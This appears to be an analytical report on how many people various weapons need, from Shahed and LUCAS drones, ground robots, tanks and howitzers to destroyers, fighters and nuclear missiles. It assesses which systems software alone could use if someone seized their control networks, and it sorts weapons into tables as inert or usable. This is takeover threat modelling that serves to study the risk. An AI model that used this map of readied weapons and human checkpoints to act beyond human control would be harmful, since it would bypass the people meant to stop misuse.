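A one-way attack drone needs much less human help once it is in the air. In its basic form, the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran, follows a route to coordinates that someone entered before launch, so it does not depend on contact with a pilot. It weighs about 200 kilograms and normally carries a 50-kilogram warhead, according to Sutton's *Russian Shahed / Geran Strike Drones*, and its reported range is 2,500 kilometres.

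Judging by its design, people have to fuel the Shahed's piston engine, fit the warhead and the small rocket that gets the drone into the air, and place the drone on its launcher. The drone weighs 200 kilograms, so lifting it takes several people or a hoist. Planning the route and loading it into the drone are computer tasks that software could in principle do entirely.

RUSI's *Russia's Iranian-Made UAVs* describes a tilting container on a truck that holds five Shaheds. Once a crew has loaded, fuelled and parked the truck, it is close to being five readied weapons, if the launch order can arrive electronically. It is unclear from public descriptions whether it can. If the crew has to press a button beside the truck, they could refuse.

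By CSIS's count, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or about 171 a day. If all of them had come from trucks that carry five drones each, crews would have had to load about 34 truckloads a day (own arithmetic). The actual number of truckloads was probably lower because Russia also launches the drones from moving vehicles, but people had to prepare every drone either way.

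The American equivalent is LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, which is based on the Shahed. It is smaller, at 2.4 by 3 metres, and typically carries about 18 kilograms of explosives, according to Aerospace America. Army Technology lists a small petrol engine with a carburettor, and launch by compressed air or rocket. LUCAS therefore needs much the same preparation as a Shahed, with less lifting.

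In December 2025, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the first squadron of LUCAS one-way attack drones in *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025). Later that month, the warship USS Santa Barbara launched a LUCAS in the Gulf, the first launch from a ship at sea, Janes reported. US forces first used the drone in combat in the 2026 war with Iran. In August 2026, CENTCOM (2026) announced a second task force, in which Americans and regional partners will operate attack drones in the air, on the sea and underwater.

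Neither the American nor the Russian military appears to have published the size of a launch team. Army Recognition's *U.S. Central Command Deploys First Combat Drone Task Force* says the LUCAS unit combines special operations staff, Air Force drone operators and Army software developers, but this list covers the whole task force. Each launcher probably needs a handful of people, given the drones' weight and the launchers' simple design, but this is a guess and leaves out drivers, guards and whoever chooses the targets.

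| Drone | People | Work by hand before flight | People needed during flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | 3–6 per strike (CSIS) | Fit explosive and battery, carry to launch point | Pilot, usually with a navigator; a commander approves |
| Reaper | About 108 per continuous patrol of four aircraft (CSIS, own sum) | Repair, fuel, load weapons, start up | Pilot and sensor operator, in shifts |
| Shahed or LUCAS | No published figure; perhaps a handful per launcher (own guess) | Fuel, fit warhead, load launcher | None on a preset route |

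Either the FPV drone or the one-way attack drone has the smallest crew in the table, depending on which guess is used, but when the crew works matters more here than its size. An FPV team has to work during the attack. The crew of a Shahed, a one-way attack drone, can finish hours earlier and leave a loaded truck behind, so someone who seized control of only the software would get more use out of Shaheds.

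### What autonomy in flight removes

CSIS calls the link to the operator the shared weakness of today's uncrewed systems. If jamming, hills or distance break it, most drones crash or drift off course, so armies are adding software that can fly the last part of the route without an operator. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also describes both functions. According to the column, Ukraine insists that humans will still make targeting decisions, while Russia shows no such concern.

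CSIS judges that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", which would require a drone to receive a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellite signals, find and identify a target and choose how to strike it. Under the Pentagon's looser definition, a drone only has to select and attack the target by itself to count as autonomous. That difference may explain why CSIS gives two accounts of Russian drones such as the V2U, which might meet the Pentagon's definition but not the stricter one.

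The Week reports that a drone killed three Ukrainian civilians outside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in August 2026. AI is believed to have guided it the whole way, but the article gives no source or evidence for this. It is hard to establish afterward, because finding a processor in the wreckage that could have chosen the target doesn't rule out that a pilot chose it.

If the reports are right that a drone can now do everything after take-off, software can do three of the four jobs on CSIS's list (pilot, sensor operator and commander), leaving only the engineer's. A team of three to six might shrink to one or two people (own estimate), who would prepare the drones, fit their explosives and set them out. This would be a large saving for an army that is short of soldiers, but it would also remove most of the people who could notice that an order made no sense. How fast armies are automating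 the fitting of explosives too is discussed later.

### Attacks with no soldiers at the target

Operation Spiderweb is the clearest case of small drones attacking from launchers with no pilot nearby. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used FPV quadcopters to attack bombers at several Russian air bases, some thousands of kilometres from the front. Trucks had carried the drones close to the bases in wooden cabins, hidden under roofs that opened by remote control to let them take off.

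President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine's drone attack on Russian aircraft had used 117 drones, with a corresponding number of operators, and had taken one year, six months and nine days from the start of planning. That is about one operator per drone, even though the drones could correct their course after losing a signal. The operator count excludes the people who built the cabins that hid the drones, fitted and charged the drones, smuggled them into Russia and arranged the transport. Russian media reported that some of the truck drivers did not know what they were carrying. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and about 10 of those destroyed.

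When the roofs opened, the 117 drones were fully readied weapons, since a signal from far away was enough to launch them. People had spent a year and a half preparing them, and the drones could attack only once. An intruder who had seized the launch signal the night before could have sent the drones somewhere else within their short range, but a year earlier would have found only a plan and some parts.

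In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard Brigade, known as Khartiia or Charter, attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with robots instead of infantry. SOFX's *Ukraine Conducts First Ground Attack Using Only Robots and Drones* reports that the brigade used dozens of machines. Ground robots cleared paths, laid mines and fired machine guns, while drones overhead watched the area and delivered explosives. The brigade had a strong reason to try this, since it had about 2,000 troops around Lyptsi facing about 6,000 Russians.

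According to Red Diamond (2025), a US Army publication, planning had begun in July, five months before the attack. Earlier attempts to use ground robots in assaults had shown that the teams needed more maintenance and training, so the brigade worked on both. It also studied the terrain and the Russian jamming, and added AI to help with targeting. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* describes a war of attrition with wide no-man's-lands, and says it is unclear whether replacing infantry with ground robots will change that.

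In the summer of 2025, a single Droid TW 12.7, a ground robot with a heavy machine gun, defended an intersection for 45 days, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). Drones overhead spotted Russian movements and passed the data to the robot's remote operator. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps called it the country's first fully robotic defence of a position. Presumably somebody resupplied the robot with ammunition and battery power, or sent another machine to do so.

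Andriy Biletskyi, who commands that corps, has argued that units with ground robots could cut their need for frontline infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026 and perhaps by 80% at some unspecified later date, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. He has an interest in the programme's success. The robots' workload has grown, and Ukrainian forces recorded 31,398 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in October 2026, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces airdropped a ground robot onto the left bank*. Those missions move food, ammunition and wounded soldiers, so robots are taking over some of the carrying that other weapons depend on.

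The July 2026 operation was a landing on the Kinburn Spit, a narrow strip of sand at the mouth of the Dnipro that Russia had occupied since 2022. Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade released a video of it on 13 July. In the video, described by Newdick (2026) in *Ukraine Lands Armed Robot Ashore In Russian-Held Territory Via Drone Boat*, an uncrewed boat with an outboard motor runs onto the beach and lowers a ramp. A wheeled robot with a machine gun drives off, moves along the shore and fires at a target, while a drone films from above and the boat leaves.

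In a statement quoted by York (2026) in *'A new era of war begins'*, the brigade called it the first known combat mission of its type. The military result is less clear. Naval News' *History in the Making* counted at least three rounds in one close-up, two of which hit the sand in front of the target, and suggested that the robot was firing at the limit of its range. Nobody reported any damage or casualties, or whether the brigade got the robot back.

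There may have been no Russians at the target. Ukraine's southern command had said on 25 June that Russian forces were retreating from the spit. But Denys Nosikov, who commands the Ukrainian grouping in the area, told 24 Канал's *Працюємо щодня* that Russian soldiers were still holding on there and hiding in burrows. He also said the landing was part of a larger operation with another brigade, the 122nd. Trench Art (2026) dates the landing to 25 June, reports several boats and robots, and judges it "probably more an experiment than a serious military operation", which seems fair on the public evidence.

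The evidence doesn't establish that the raid was completely automated, as Naval News described it. The robot appears to be a Rys, a model that typically has AI to help detect and track targets, but nothing in the footage shows that software chose the target. The brigade credited systematic training and the courage of its crews, according to Інше ТВ's *Миколаївські тероборонівці провели унікальну операцію на Кінбурнському напрямку* (2026). It didn't say how many people took part. If each of the three machines in the video had its own operator, at least three people took part, not counting anyone who loaded the gun, put the robot on the boat or planned the route (own estimate).

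A Ukrainian operation made public in November 2026 gives a better idea of the team behind such an attack. According to UNN's *Marines deployed a ground robot on the occupied left bank*, a large drone carried a small ground robot with a 7-kilogram warhead across the Dnipro and set it down on the Russian-held side. The operation took a platoon of ground-robot operators and crews for reconnaissance drones, bomber drones and FPV drones, which attacked Russian positions along the route. The robot stopped at the entrance to a building used by Russian drone operators. When a soldier came out, a Ukrainian operator set off the charge.

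## Which tanks, guns, aircraft and ships cannot be used without people?

Ground robots like these are still a small part of most armed forces. Tanks, howitzers, fighters and warships have people inside or beside them, and controls designed for hands and feet. Some of those controls move a valve or a cable directly, so a computer can't work them until someone installs a motor. Others only send an electrical signal, which software might be able to send instead. Even where every control is electronic, people still have to load the fuel and ammunition.

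### Tanks with and without a loader

The American M1 Abrams has a crew of four: a commander, a gunner, a loader and a driver. Before every shot, the loader lifts a shell and pushes it into the breech. Each shell weighs about 40 pounds (18 kilograms), according to the First Division Museum. The driver lies back in the hull, steers with a motorcycle-style handlebar, twists a grip to accelerate and brakes with a pedal, according to HowStuffWorks' *M1 Crew*.

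The gunner's job is the most computerised of the four. A computer works out the aim, powered drives turn the turret, and an electrical signal fires the gun. If a crew left an Abrams with the power on and a shell in the breech, software with access to the turret might be able to fire that shell, but it couldn't load another.

Most Russian tanks and France's Leclerc have an autoloader instead of a fourth crew member. In the T-72, the autoloader is a carousel under the turret floor that holds 22 shells and their propellant. The gunner picks a type of ammunition, and the machine finds it, lifts it and rams it into the gun. The tank carries more shells elsewhere, but the crew must move them into the carousel by hand.

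The autoloader does the loader's heaviest task for 22 shots, but the commander still searches for targets, the gunner aims and the driver drives. They also refuel the tank, clear jams and put a broken track back on, with one fewer person than an Abrams crew. Russia's newer T-14 has nobody in the turret, but it still has a crew of three, who sit together in the hull.

### From the towed gun to the robotic turret

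A towed howitzer depends on people for nearly everything. The American M777 usually has a crew of about eight. They unhitch it from its truck, lower its legs and dig in the spades that stop it from rolling backward. A digital sight can show them where to point the barrel, but they move it by turning handwheels.

A self-propelled gun sits on its own armoured vehicle and has machinery that does some of the crew's work. Australia's Huntsman, a version of the South Korean K9, has a crew of five and a system that handles and rams the shells automatically, according to The Cove's *Protected Mobile Fires*. It can fire up to six rounds a minute, or two a minute over a longer period. The crew still has to load the propellant, but the turret of the newer K9A2 does that mechanically too and reduces the crew to three.

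Defense Update, a defence magazine, says Sweden's truck-mounted Archer has the first gun turret of this kind that works by itself. The magazine also warns that an automated gun can be slower than an experienced and motivated crew. It says armies want one anyway because drones over Ukraine have made it very dangerous to stand next to a howitzer.

The German-designed RCH 155 is the most automated of the guns described here. Its automatic turret has nobody inside and is mounted on a Boxer armoured vehicle, where a crew of two sit in a separate armoured compartment. The manufacturer's product page, KNDS's *RCH 155*, describes machinery that picks up a shell, programs its fuze while ramming it, adds the propellant and aims the barrel with electric motors. An army's artillery control system can send the firing data by radio. Janes reports that the guns ordered for Britain will also have a crew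 of two.

The turret holds 144 propellant charges and 30 shells with fuzes fitted. At more than eight rounds a minute, it could fire all the shells in under four minutes. If every shot needed six charges, the propellant would run out after 24 shots (both own calculations). People have to fit the fuzes beforehand and bring more ammunition when the turret runs out.

KNDS promises fully autonomous driving and firing of the RCH 155 only for the future, although the same page describes "complete autonomy of the overall system" in command, navigation and fire control. *RCH 155 TRACKED* lists unmanned operation of the tracked version as "growth potential". The product pages don't make clear whether one of the two crew members has to release each shot by hand. If neither does, an RCH 155 that a crew had loaded, parked within range and switched on would be a readied weapon.

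### Warships and attack submarines

An Arleigh Burke-class destroyer has a crew of roughly 300, many of whom work in shifts, called watches, that keep the ship running day and night. The engineering watch looks after the generators that power the ship's systems and the four gas turbines that turn its propellers. A sailor can start a turbine or change its speed from a console, so someone who had captured the ship's control network might be able to do the same.

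The console operators depend on other sailors, who check the machinery spaces for leaks, clean filters and switch to a spare pump when one fails. Without them, the ship would probably keep moving for some hours, perhaps a few days, before something clogged or overheated (my guess). Sailors can also run the engines from beside the machinery and steer from a compartment near the rudders, so a captor who held the consoles would still face a few hundred people with a second set of controls.

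Navigation is partly electronic as well. In August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's crew had moved steering and engine control between touchscreen consoles without understanding what they had done, and believed they could no longer steer. The rudders and propellers clearly responded to electronic commands, but in a crowded strait the ship also needed people who understood what was happening and could correct it.

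Software is least useful after a ship has been hit. In October 2000, suicide bombers blew a large hole in the side of the USS Cole in Aden harbour, killing 17 sailors. The survivors spent days stopping the flooding, shoring up bulkheads and restoring power. A ship with no crew might have valves and pumps that work remotely, but nobody could wedge a beam against a buckling wall. Navies are now building some ships to sail without people, which is different from removing the crew from a destroyer that needs one.

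A destroyer's weapons depend much less on the crew from minute to minute. The missiles are already in their launch cells, and the main gun can fire about 20 rounds from an automatic drum before sailors below deck have to refill it.

A Virginia-class attack submarine has a crew of more than 130. Its reactor doesn't need refuelling during the boat's life, but operators watch it constantly, while others control depth, air supply and course. Torpedo crews use hydraulic machinery to load four tubes. The boat also carries cruise missiles in vertical tubes, which need no loading at sea. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a captor with control of a network on land would have no fast way to send the boat a command unless the crew raised an antenna or trailed one near the surface.

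### Getting a fighter off the ground

A fighter needs a lot of manual work before every flight. At Joe Foss Field in South Dakota in July 2025, the 114th Fighter Wing photographed a crew chief and a fuel specialist carrying a hose to an F-16. Kunsan Air Base's *Before takeoff* shows three people in South Korea using a lift truck to guide a GBU-31, a guided bomb of about 900 kilograms, onto an F-16's wing. Teams normally take about three hours to refuel and load an F-35 with the engine off, according to MilitarySpot's *Crews Refuel and Reload F-35 During Hot Turn* (2025). To save time, crews in Nevada practised refuelling and loading with the engine running.

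The last manual step is often removing the safety pins. On an F-16, a pin keeps the AIM-9X missile's firing pin from engaging until the crew removes it before take-off, according to *Can't Stop, Won't Stop*, a photo caption from AFCENT, the US air forces in the Middle East. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a special team at the end of the runway pulls the pins from departing jets and puts them back when the jets return, according to the base's *End of runway*.

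Navy Flight Manuals' *Ground Operations*, a training text, describes the precautions crews take when arming aircraft. The pilot points any forward-firing weapons toward unpopulated land, sets the armament switches to off or safe, and keeps both hands where the arming crew can see them. These precautions guard against an accidental electrical signal, but they work equally well against a deliberate one. While a pin is in place, it physically blocks the weapon from firing, whoever sends the signal. A fighter on the ground is therefore ready to attack only after crews pull the pins, usually minutes before take-off. Fighters on alert may wait fuelled and loaded for much longer, but a pilot still has to climb in and start the engine.

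### Why computerised controls are not enough

The case for software control looks stronger for aircraft. The F-16 is *fly-by-wire*, which means that the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to a flight computer, and the computer moves the control surfaces. No cables connect the stick to the wings and tail. It might therefore seem that anyone who controlled the computer could fly the jet.

Software already takes over from pilots in emergencies. Many F-16s have a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls its wings level and pulls it up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a more extensive system on a modified F-16. The software constantly calculates whether the aircraft could still return to safe flight using a preset manoeuvre. The pilot's commands pass through unchanged when the aircraft is far from its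 limits on altitude, area and g-force. As it approaches a limit, the software mixes in more of the preset manoeuvre, and in the extreme case it overrides the pilot's commands completely. In 14 tests over five flights, it kept the jet within these limits, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

Fly-by-wire gives the flight computer control of the surfaces that turn the aircraft, so software can overrule the pilot's stick. But in a standard F-16 the pilot still has to move the throttle, lower the landing gear, work the brakes and set dozens of switches. Fly-by-wire doesn't provide a motor for every lever or a radio link through which someone else could give the orders.

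### How Boeing turned F-16s into drones

The US Air Force paid Boeing to convert retired F-16s into QF-16s, which can fly with or without a pilot, because it needed realistic targets for its missiles. Boeing delivered the last of 127 at the end of 2025, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing Marks Final Delivery of Converted QF-16 Target Drone to USAF* (2025).

Each conversion usually took about six months. A presentation by Boeing's programme manager, Insinna (2010), in *QF-16 Full Scale Aerial Target*, lists what the company planned to add:

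- an automatic flight control system that handles take-off, landing, programmed manoeuvres and the throttle
- a radio system that connects it to controllers on the ground
- a system for controlling whatever the aircraft carries
- a scoring system that measures how close a missile came
- a smoke generator, so that people can see the aircraft from far away
- a system that can end the flight on command or automatically

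That last system uses explosive charges near the middle of the fuselage. The QF-16 has the scoring and smoke systems, and probably the charges, because it is a target. An army that wanted a crewless fighter could leave out the scoring and smoke systems, but it would need the flight control system and the radio link. The conversions also depended on careful manual work. In 2015, inspectors found badly made wiring splices and poor cable routing on a QF-16 and then similar faults on the first three production aircraft, according to *QF-16 FSAT*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office.

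The QF-16 is strong evidence that a crewed fighter can be converted into an uncrewed one, but not just by sending new software to the fleet. Deliveries ran from February 2015 to November 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *QF-16 Full-Scale Aerial Target*, which works out at about 12 aircraft a year (own arithmetic). Better funding could have sped up the conversions, but technicians would still have had to open up each aircraft.

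Even a finished QF-16 needs people on the ground. Boeing built equipment to test the drone systems before every unpiloted flight, and the aircraft flies from bases with their own drone control systems, Tyndall in Florida and Holloman in New Mexico. It also makes a poor fighter, because the Air Force usually removed the radar and cannon while the aircraft was in storage, and Boeing put ballast where the radar had been.

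### AI pilots with human pilots aboard

The QF-16 follows remote commands and programmed manoeuvres. The X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force rebuilt for research, has flown with AI making the tactical choices. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, called the X-62A "highly modified" and said a recent upgrade had added a system for autonomous control. Four teams flew their AI programs on it in the first tests.

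Later in 2023, the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, passing as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. The programme made 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

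By August 2026, the AI was working with real sensor data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live jet over eight flights, using an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin helped build the system and has a product to promote, but the number of flights is at least easy to check. In another project, Have Remy, AI flew manoeuvres to dodge simulated missiles. Human pilots took off and then handed over control with a tablet, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*.

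These results are enough to reject the old objection that only a human could fly a fighter in combat, but they don't show how the AI would do alone. FlightGlobal notes that the X-62A always flies with a safety pilot, who can deal with an engine fault or an unexpected aircraft nearby. People also prepared the jet beforehand, and the dogfights tested only part of a mission.

The Air Force is putting AI into more ordinary F-16s through a programme called VENOM. Six jets are getting a kit that connects AI to the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software (DARPA, 2026). An AI program flew one of them for the first time in July 2026. The kit includes an auto-throttle, which lets the AI control thrust as well as the control surfaces (King, *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*). The work and ground tests took more than two years after the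 first jets arrived for modification in April 2024.

A pilot sits in the cockpit on every flight of the VENOM test F-16s and can switch between human and AI control. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) quotes a squadron commander who promised that none of these jets would ever "fly by itself" without a human component. That is a rule for a test programme, and it doesn't prove that the aircraft couldn't fly without a pilot. But a standard F-16 has a hardware limit, because it lacks the test jets' new throttle.

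Sweden's Gripen E suggests that AI can fly some crewed fighters without added hardware. On 28 May 2025, an AI program called Centaur flew a Gripen E through a mock long-range battle over the Baltic. Saab, which makes the fighter, says that the aircraft was a standard one with current software and that Centaur ran on its normal computers. The integration took about eight weeks, according to Felstead (2025), *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*. Saab has since flown its own AI program on the Gripen E, again without a special test aircraft, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*.

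If Saab's account is right, software alone can steer some modern fighters once they are flying, so the F-16's missing throttle motor may not protect every air force. However, Centaur only signalled to the pilot when to fire, and a safety pilot was on standby throughout, according to Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025). Saab's engineers also had full access to the aircraft and help from its designers. Nothing in the reports suggests that Centaur started the engine, took off or landed, and ground crews had to prepare the Gripen as they would for any flight.

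### Which of them would respond to a command?

The table sorts these weapons by what software could do with them as built, without human help or interference from the crew. Crew sizes are typical figures, and the last column is this report's own judgement.

| Weapon | Crew | Under software control alone |
|---|---|---|
| Towed howitzer | About 8 | Inert |
| Tank with a human loader | 4 | Inert, except perhaps for one shell already in the breech |
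| Tank with an autoloader | 3 | Inert in older models; newer ones might fire from where they stand |
| Self-propelled gun such as the Huntsman | 5 | Inert after any round already loaded |
| RCH 155 | 2 | Usable once readied, for 24 to 30 shots, if no one has to release them by hand |
| Fighter on the ground | 1 or 2, plus ground crew | Inert |
| Fighter in the air | 1 or 2 | Usable in part on some models |
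| Destroyer | About 300 | Usable in part: missiles and gun, and movement until machinery fails |
| Attack submarine | More than 130 | Usable in part at most, and hard to reach by radio |

The newer tanks and fighters already in flight are the least certain entries. In both cases, the answer depends on whether an outside command can reach the controls, and manufacturers rarely publish that. A fighter in flight also still has a pilot aboard, who could try to regain control. Test pilots on the X-62A had a switch that disconnected the AI, but an ordinary fighter wouldn't necessarily have one that worked if its software had been taken over.

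The destroyer is hard to classify because it is a single crewed weapon in a count of ships but can hold up to 96 readied missiles, which could be counted separately.

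## Can nuclear weapons be launched without people at the weapon?

A nuclear missile in a silo can launch with nobody near it. Its fuel and warhead are already in place, like those of the missiles in a destroyer's launch cells. The officers who would launch it work in an underground control centre miles away. But most nuclear weapons are not in silos. The United States, Russia and China together have about 8,700 warheads available for use, and only about a third of those are on missiles of any kind (this report's calculation, explained below). Most of those missiles are on submarines or trucks, which need crews. Even a silo missile should not launch until several people in different places have each acted.

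### Missiles in silos

The American silo missile is the Minuteman III, which the Department of War's *Importance of the Nuclear Triad* describes as standing ready in hardened silos. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* counts 400 of these missiles, each with one warhead, among 450 launchers, so about 50 silos are empty. The manufacturer casts solid fuel into the missile's motors, so nobody has to fuel it before launch. Buried cables connect the silos to control centres, each staffed around the clock by two officers. At launch, machinery opens the silo door and the motor ignites.

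People still have to maintain the silos, and poor maintenance can make a launch fail. In early 2024, US intelligence reported that corruption in China's missile forces had left some silos with lids that didn't work well enough for a launch. That spring, satellite images showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, in China's northern desert. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues think the covers probably sheltered repairs to the lids (*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026). They work at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group whose estimates of nuclear arsenals are the most widely used.

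Some silo missiles burn liquid fuel, which a crew may have to load before launch. Russia's 40 SS-18 missiles use propellants that can stay in the tanks for years, so the missiles are kept fuelled in their silos. China has traditionally fuelled its oldest long-range missile, the DF-5, shortly before launch, a slow job for a crew handling toxic chemicals. Public sources do not show whether China now keeps any of its 23 DF-5s fuelled. China is building 30 more silos for liquid-fuelled missiles and 320 for solid-fuelled ones.

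### Missiles on submarines

A missile submarine's weapons are also fuelled and fitted with warheads before the boat leaves port. But an American Ohio-class submarine has a crew of about 155, who run the reactor, receive the launch order by radio, bring the boat to a shallow depth, hold it nearly still and prepare the missiles. The captain can't launch alone because the process takes people in several parts of the boat.

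Many of these missiles are in port at any given time. The United States has 14 missile submarines, of which about 12 normally have missiles assigned, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). One or two of those 12 are usually in maintenance. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America*, using figures from about 2021, counted only four or five boats on constant "hard alert" in their patrol areas. At the present average of about 81 warheads per boat, those boats would carry 320 to 400 of the roughly 970 warheads on American submarines (own arithmetic).

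China has six missile submarines. US officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that the boats carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed this publicly.

### Missiles on trucks

Russia has 198 road-mobile launchers for long-range missiles. Kristensen and colleagues' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* estimates that they carry 558 warheads, or 63% of the warheads on Russia's land-based long-range missiles (own arithmetic). The missiles are solid-fuelled and travel with their warheads fitted. To fire one, a crew normally drives the launcher to a site, levels it and raises the missile with hydraulic rams. The launchers' garages have sliding roofs, so a crew may be able to fire from inside.

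The crew of a mobile missile can respond to an attack quickly. In an exercise in November 2021, a Chinese launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual response is to move away, but the commander ordered his troops to launch from where they were. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the report of the exercise did not make clear whether the battalion had a nuclear role, but in either case soldiers at the launcher did the work. China also trains launcher drivers to fire the missile in case the specialists are dead.

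### Bombers

*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that American bombers don't normally carry nuclear weapons. About 300 weapons are stored at the bomber bases, roughly 200 cruise missiles and 100 bombs, and about 500 more are in central storage elsewhere. Before a bomber could attack, ground crews would have to bring the weapons out, load them onto the aircraft and fuel it, and an aircrew would have to fly it. The Air Force practises getting its B-52s ready every April at Minot, in North Dakota.

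The usual word for these 300 weapons, "deployed", is therefore misleading about the physical steps needed to launch them. Kristensen and colleagues apply the word to any weapon at a bomber base because crews could load the weapon quickly. New START, the US–Russian arms control treaty that expired in February 2026, counted every deployed bomber as one warhead, which was even less accurate.

Russia also keeps its bomber weapons off the aircraft. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 200 of the 586 weapons are at bomber bases and the rest are in central storage.

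The United States has another 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at six or seven air bases in Europe. The US Air Force has custody of them, but in a war allied pilots would drop some from their own countries' aircraft. Using one of those would require American custodians to hand it over and an allied ground crew and pilot to take it.

### Warheads that people would have to fetch

Russia's largest group of stored weapons is its 1,794 shorter-range (non-strategic) warheads, which make up 41% of its stockpile (own arithmetic) and are meant for ships, aircraft, air defences and army missiles. Russia keeps them apart from their launchers, but many of the storage sites are close to the units that would use them, so Kristensen and colleagues think Russia could move them at short notice.

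China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. Most are in regional storage sites and a hardened central site in the Qinling mountains. Each regional missile base has a special unit that stores, manages and moves its warheads. A support regiment may transport them to the missile brigades by road or rail. At the new silo fields, brigade staff probably attach the warheads on site, while other brigades probably rely on their base for this.

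Analysts describe six stages of Chinese nuclear alert. In the first three, the missile bases go from everyday readiness to maximum readiness. In the fourth, certain base commanders gain authority to launch if they receive a formal order from the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. In the fifth, mobile units go to their launch sites and silo crews make their final preparations. The sixth is the launch order. The sequence does not require warheads to be on missiles in peacetime, because China expects a period of tension during which it can attach them.

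That may be changing. The Pentagon said in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. Kristensen and colleagues looked for widespread loading in commercial satellite images and didn't find it, though they may have missed it. Even a missile in a silo may have no warhead. They think a few Chinese missiles might carry warheads, but doubt that President Xi Jinping would normally hand warheads to a force whose leaders he recently purged.

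### How many warheads need no more work?

The table shows where the three countries' warheads were in early 2026. The totals come from Kristensen and Korda. The split between Russia's silo and mobile missiles was calculated for this report from the missile counts and estimated warheads per missile in *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*. All figures are approximate and exclude retired warheads.

| Location | United States | Russia | China | All three | Share |
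|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | 400 | 334 | – | 734 | 8% |
| Submarine missiles | 970 | 704 | – | 1,674 | 19% |
| Road-mobile missiles | 0 | 558 | – | 558 | 6% |
| Missiles, type unclear | 0 | 0 | 34 | 34 | under 1% |
| Bomber and fighter bases | 400 | 200 | 0 | 600 | 7% |
| Storage | 1,930 | 2,604 | 586 | 5,120 | 59% |
| Total | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 8,720 | 100% |

About 2,400 warheads, or 28%, are on silo and submarine missiles that need no more physical preparation (own arithmetic). Adding road-mobile missiles, which a crew must still raise, and China's 34 brings the share to 34%. But only the 8% in silos could be launched with nobody at the launcher. The 28% may also be too high, because some of the submarines are in port and might have to sail first.

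The other available estimate, from Kristensen and Korda, is that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, fewer than the roughly 3,000 on the missiles of these three countries alone. Most of the difference is probably warheads on submarines that are not on patrol. The Federation of American Scientists also estimates about 2,100, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Kristensen and Korda worked on both estimates.

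The Russian and Chinese figures are the least certain. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said Russia had about 4,600 warheads, 200 more than in the table. Satellite images suggest that Russia has emptied the silos of one missile regiment to replace its missiles, so the figure of 334 may be slightly too high. It could also be too low, because it is based on five warheads per SS-18, which can carry ten. The Chinese figure of 34 is largely inferred from US intelligence claims and private remarks by American officials.

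Now that New START has expired, the shares could rise. A spokesperson for Air Force Global Strike Command said the command could put several warheads on each Minuteman III, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. The United States has about 400 spare warheads for these missiles. Fitting all of them would raise the share of American warheads on missiles from 37% to 48% (own arithmetic), but would take a great deal of work at the silos.

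China's arsenal could change faster. Kristensen and colleagues' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* assigns about 150 warheads to the missiles in the new silo fields. If China mounted them all, those missiles would carry about a quarter of its present stockpile (own arithmetic). The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many of them at higher readiness.

### Why software can't fire a silo missile by itself

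An electronic command alone is not normally enough to fire a Minuteman missile from its silo, because the launch system is designed to require separate people to act. The president makes the decision, military staff send out the order, and officers in the control centres check it and carry it out by hand. These officers are also subject to the two-person rule, under which nobody may perform a critical nuclear task alone.

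These are approval steps, since the officers move nothing at the silo. Unlike the approval on a drone pilot's screen, which is only a message, they require someone to be in the control centre and act there. An intruder who had captured the networks would still not control those officers. Whether they might obey a false order is a separate question, covered later.

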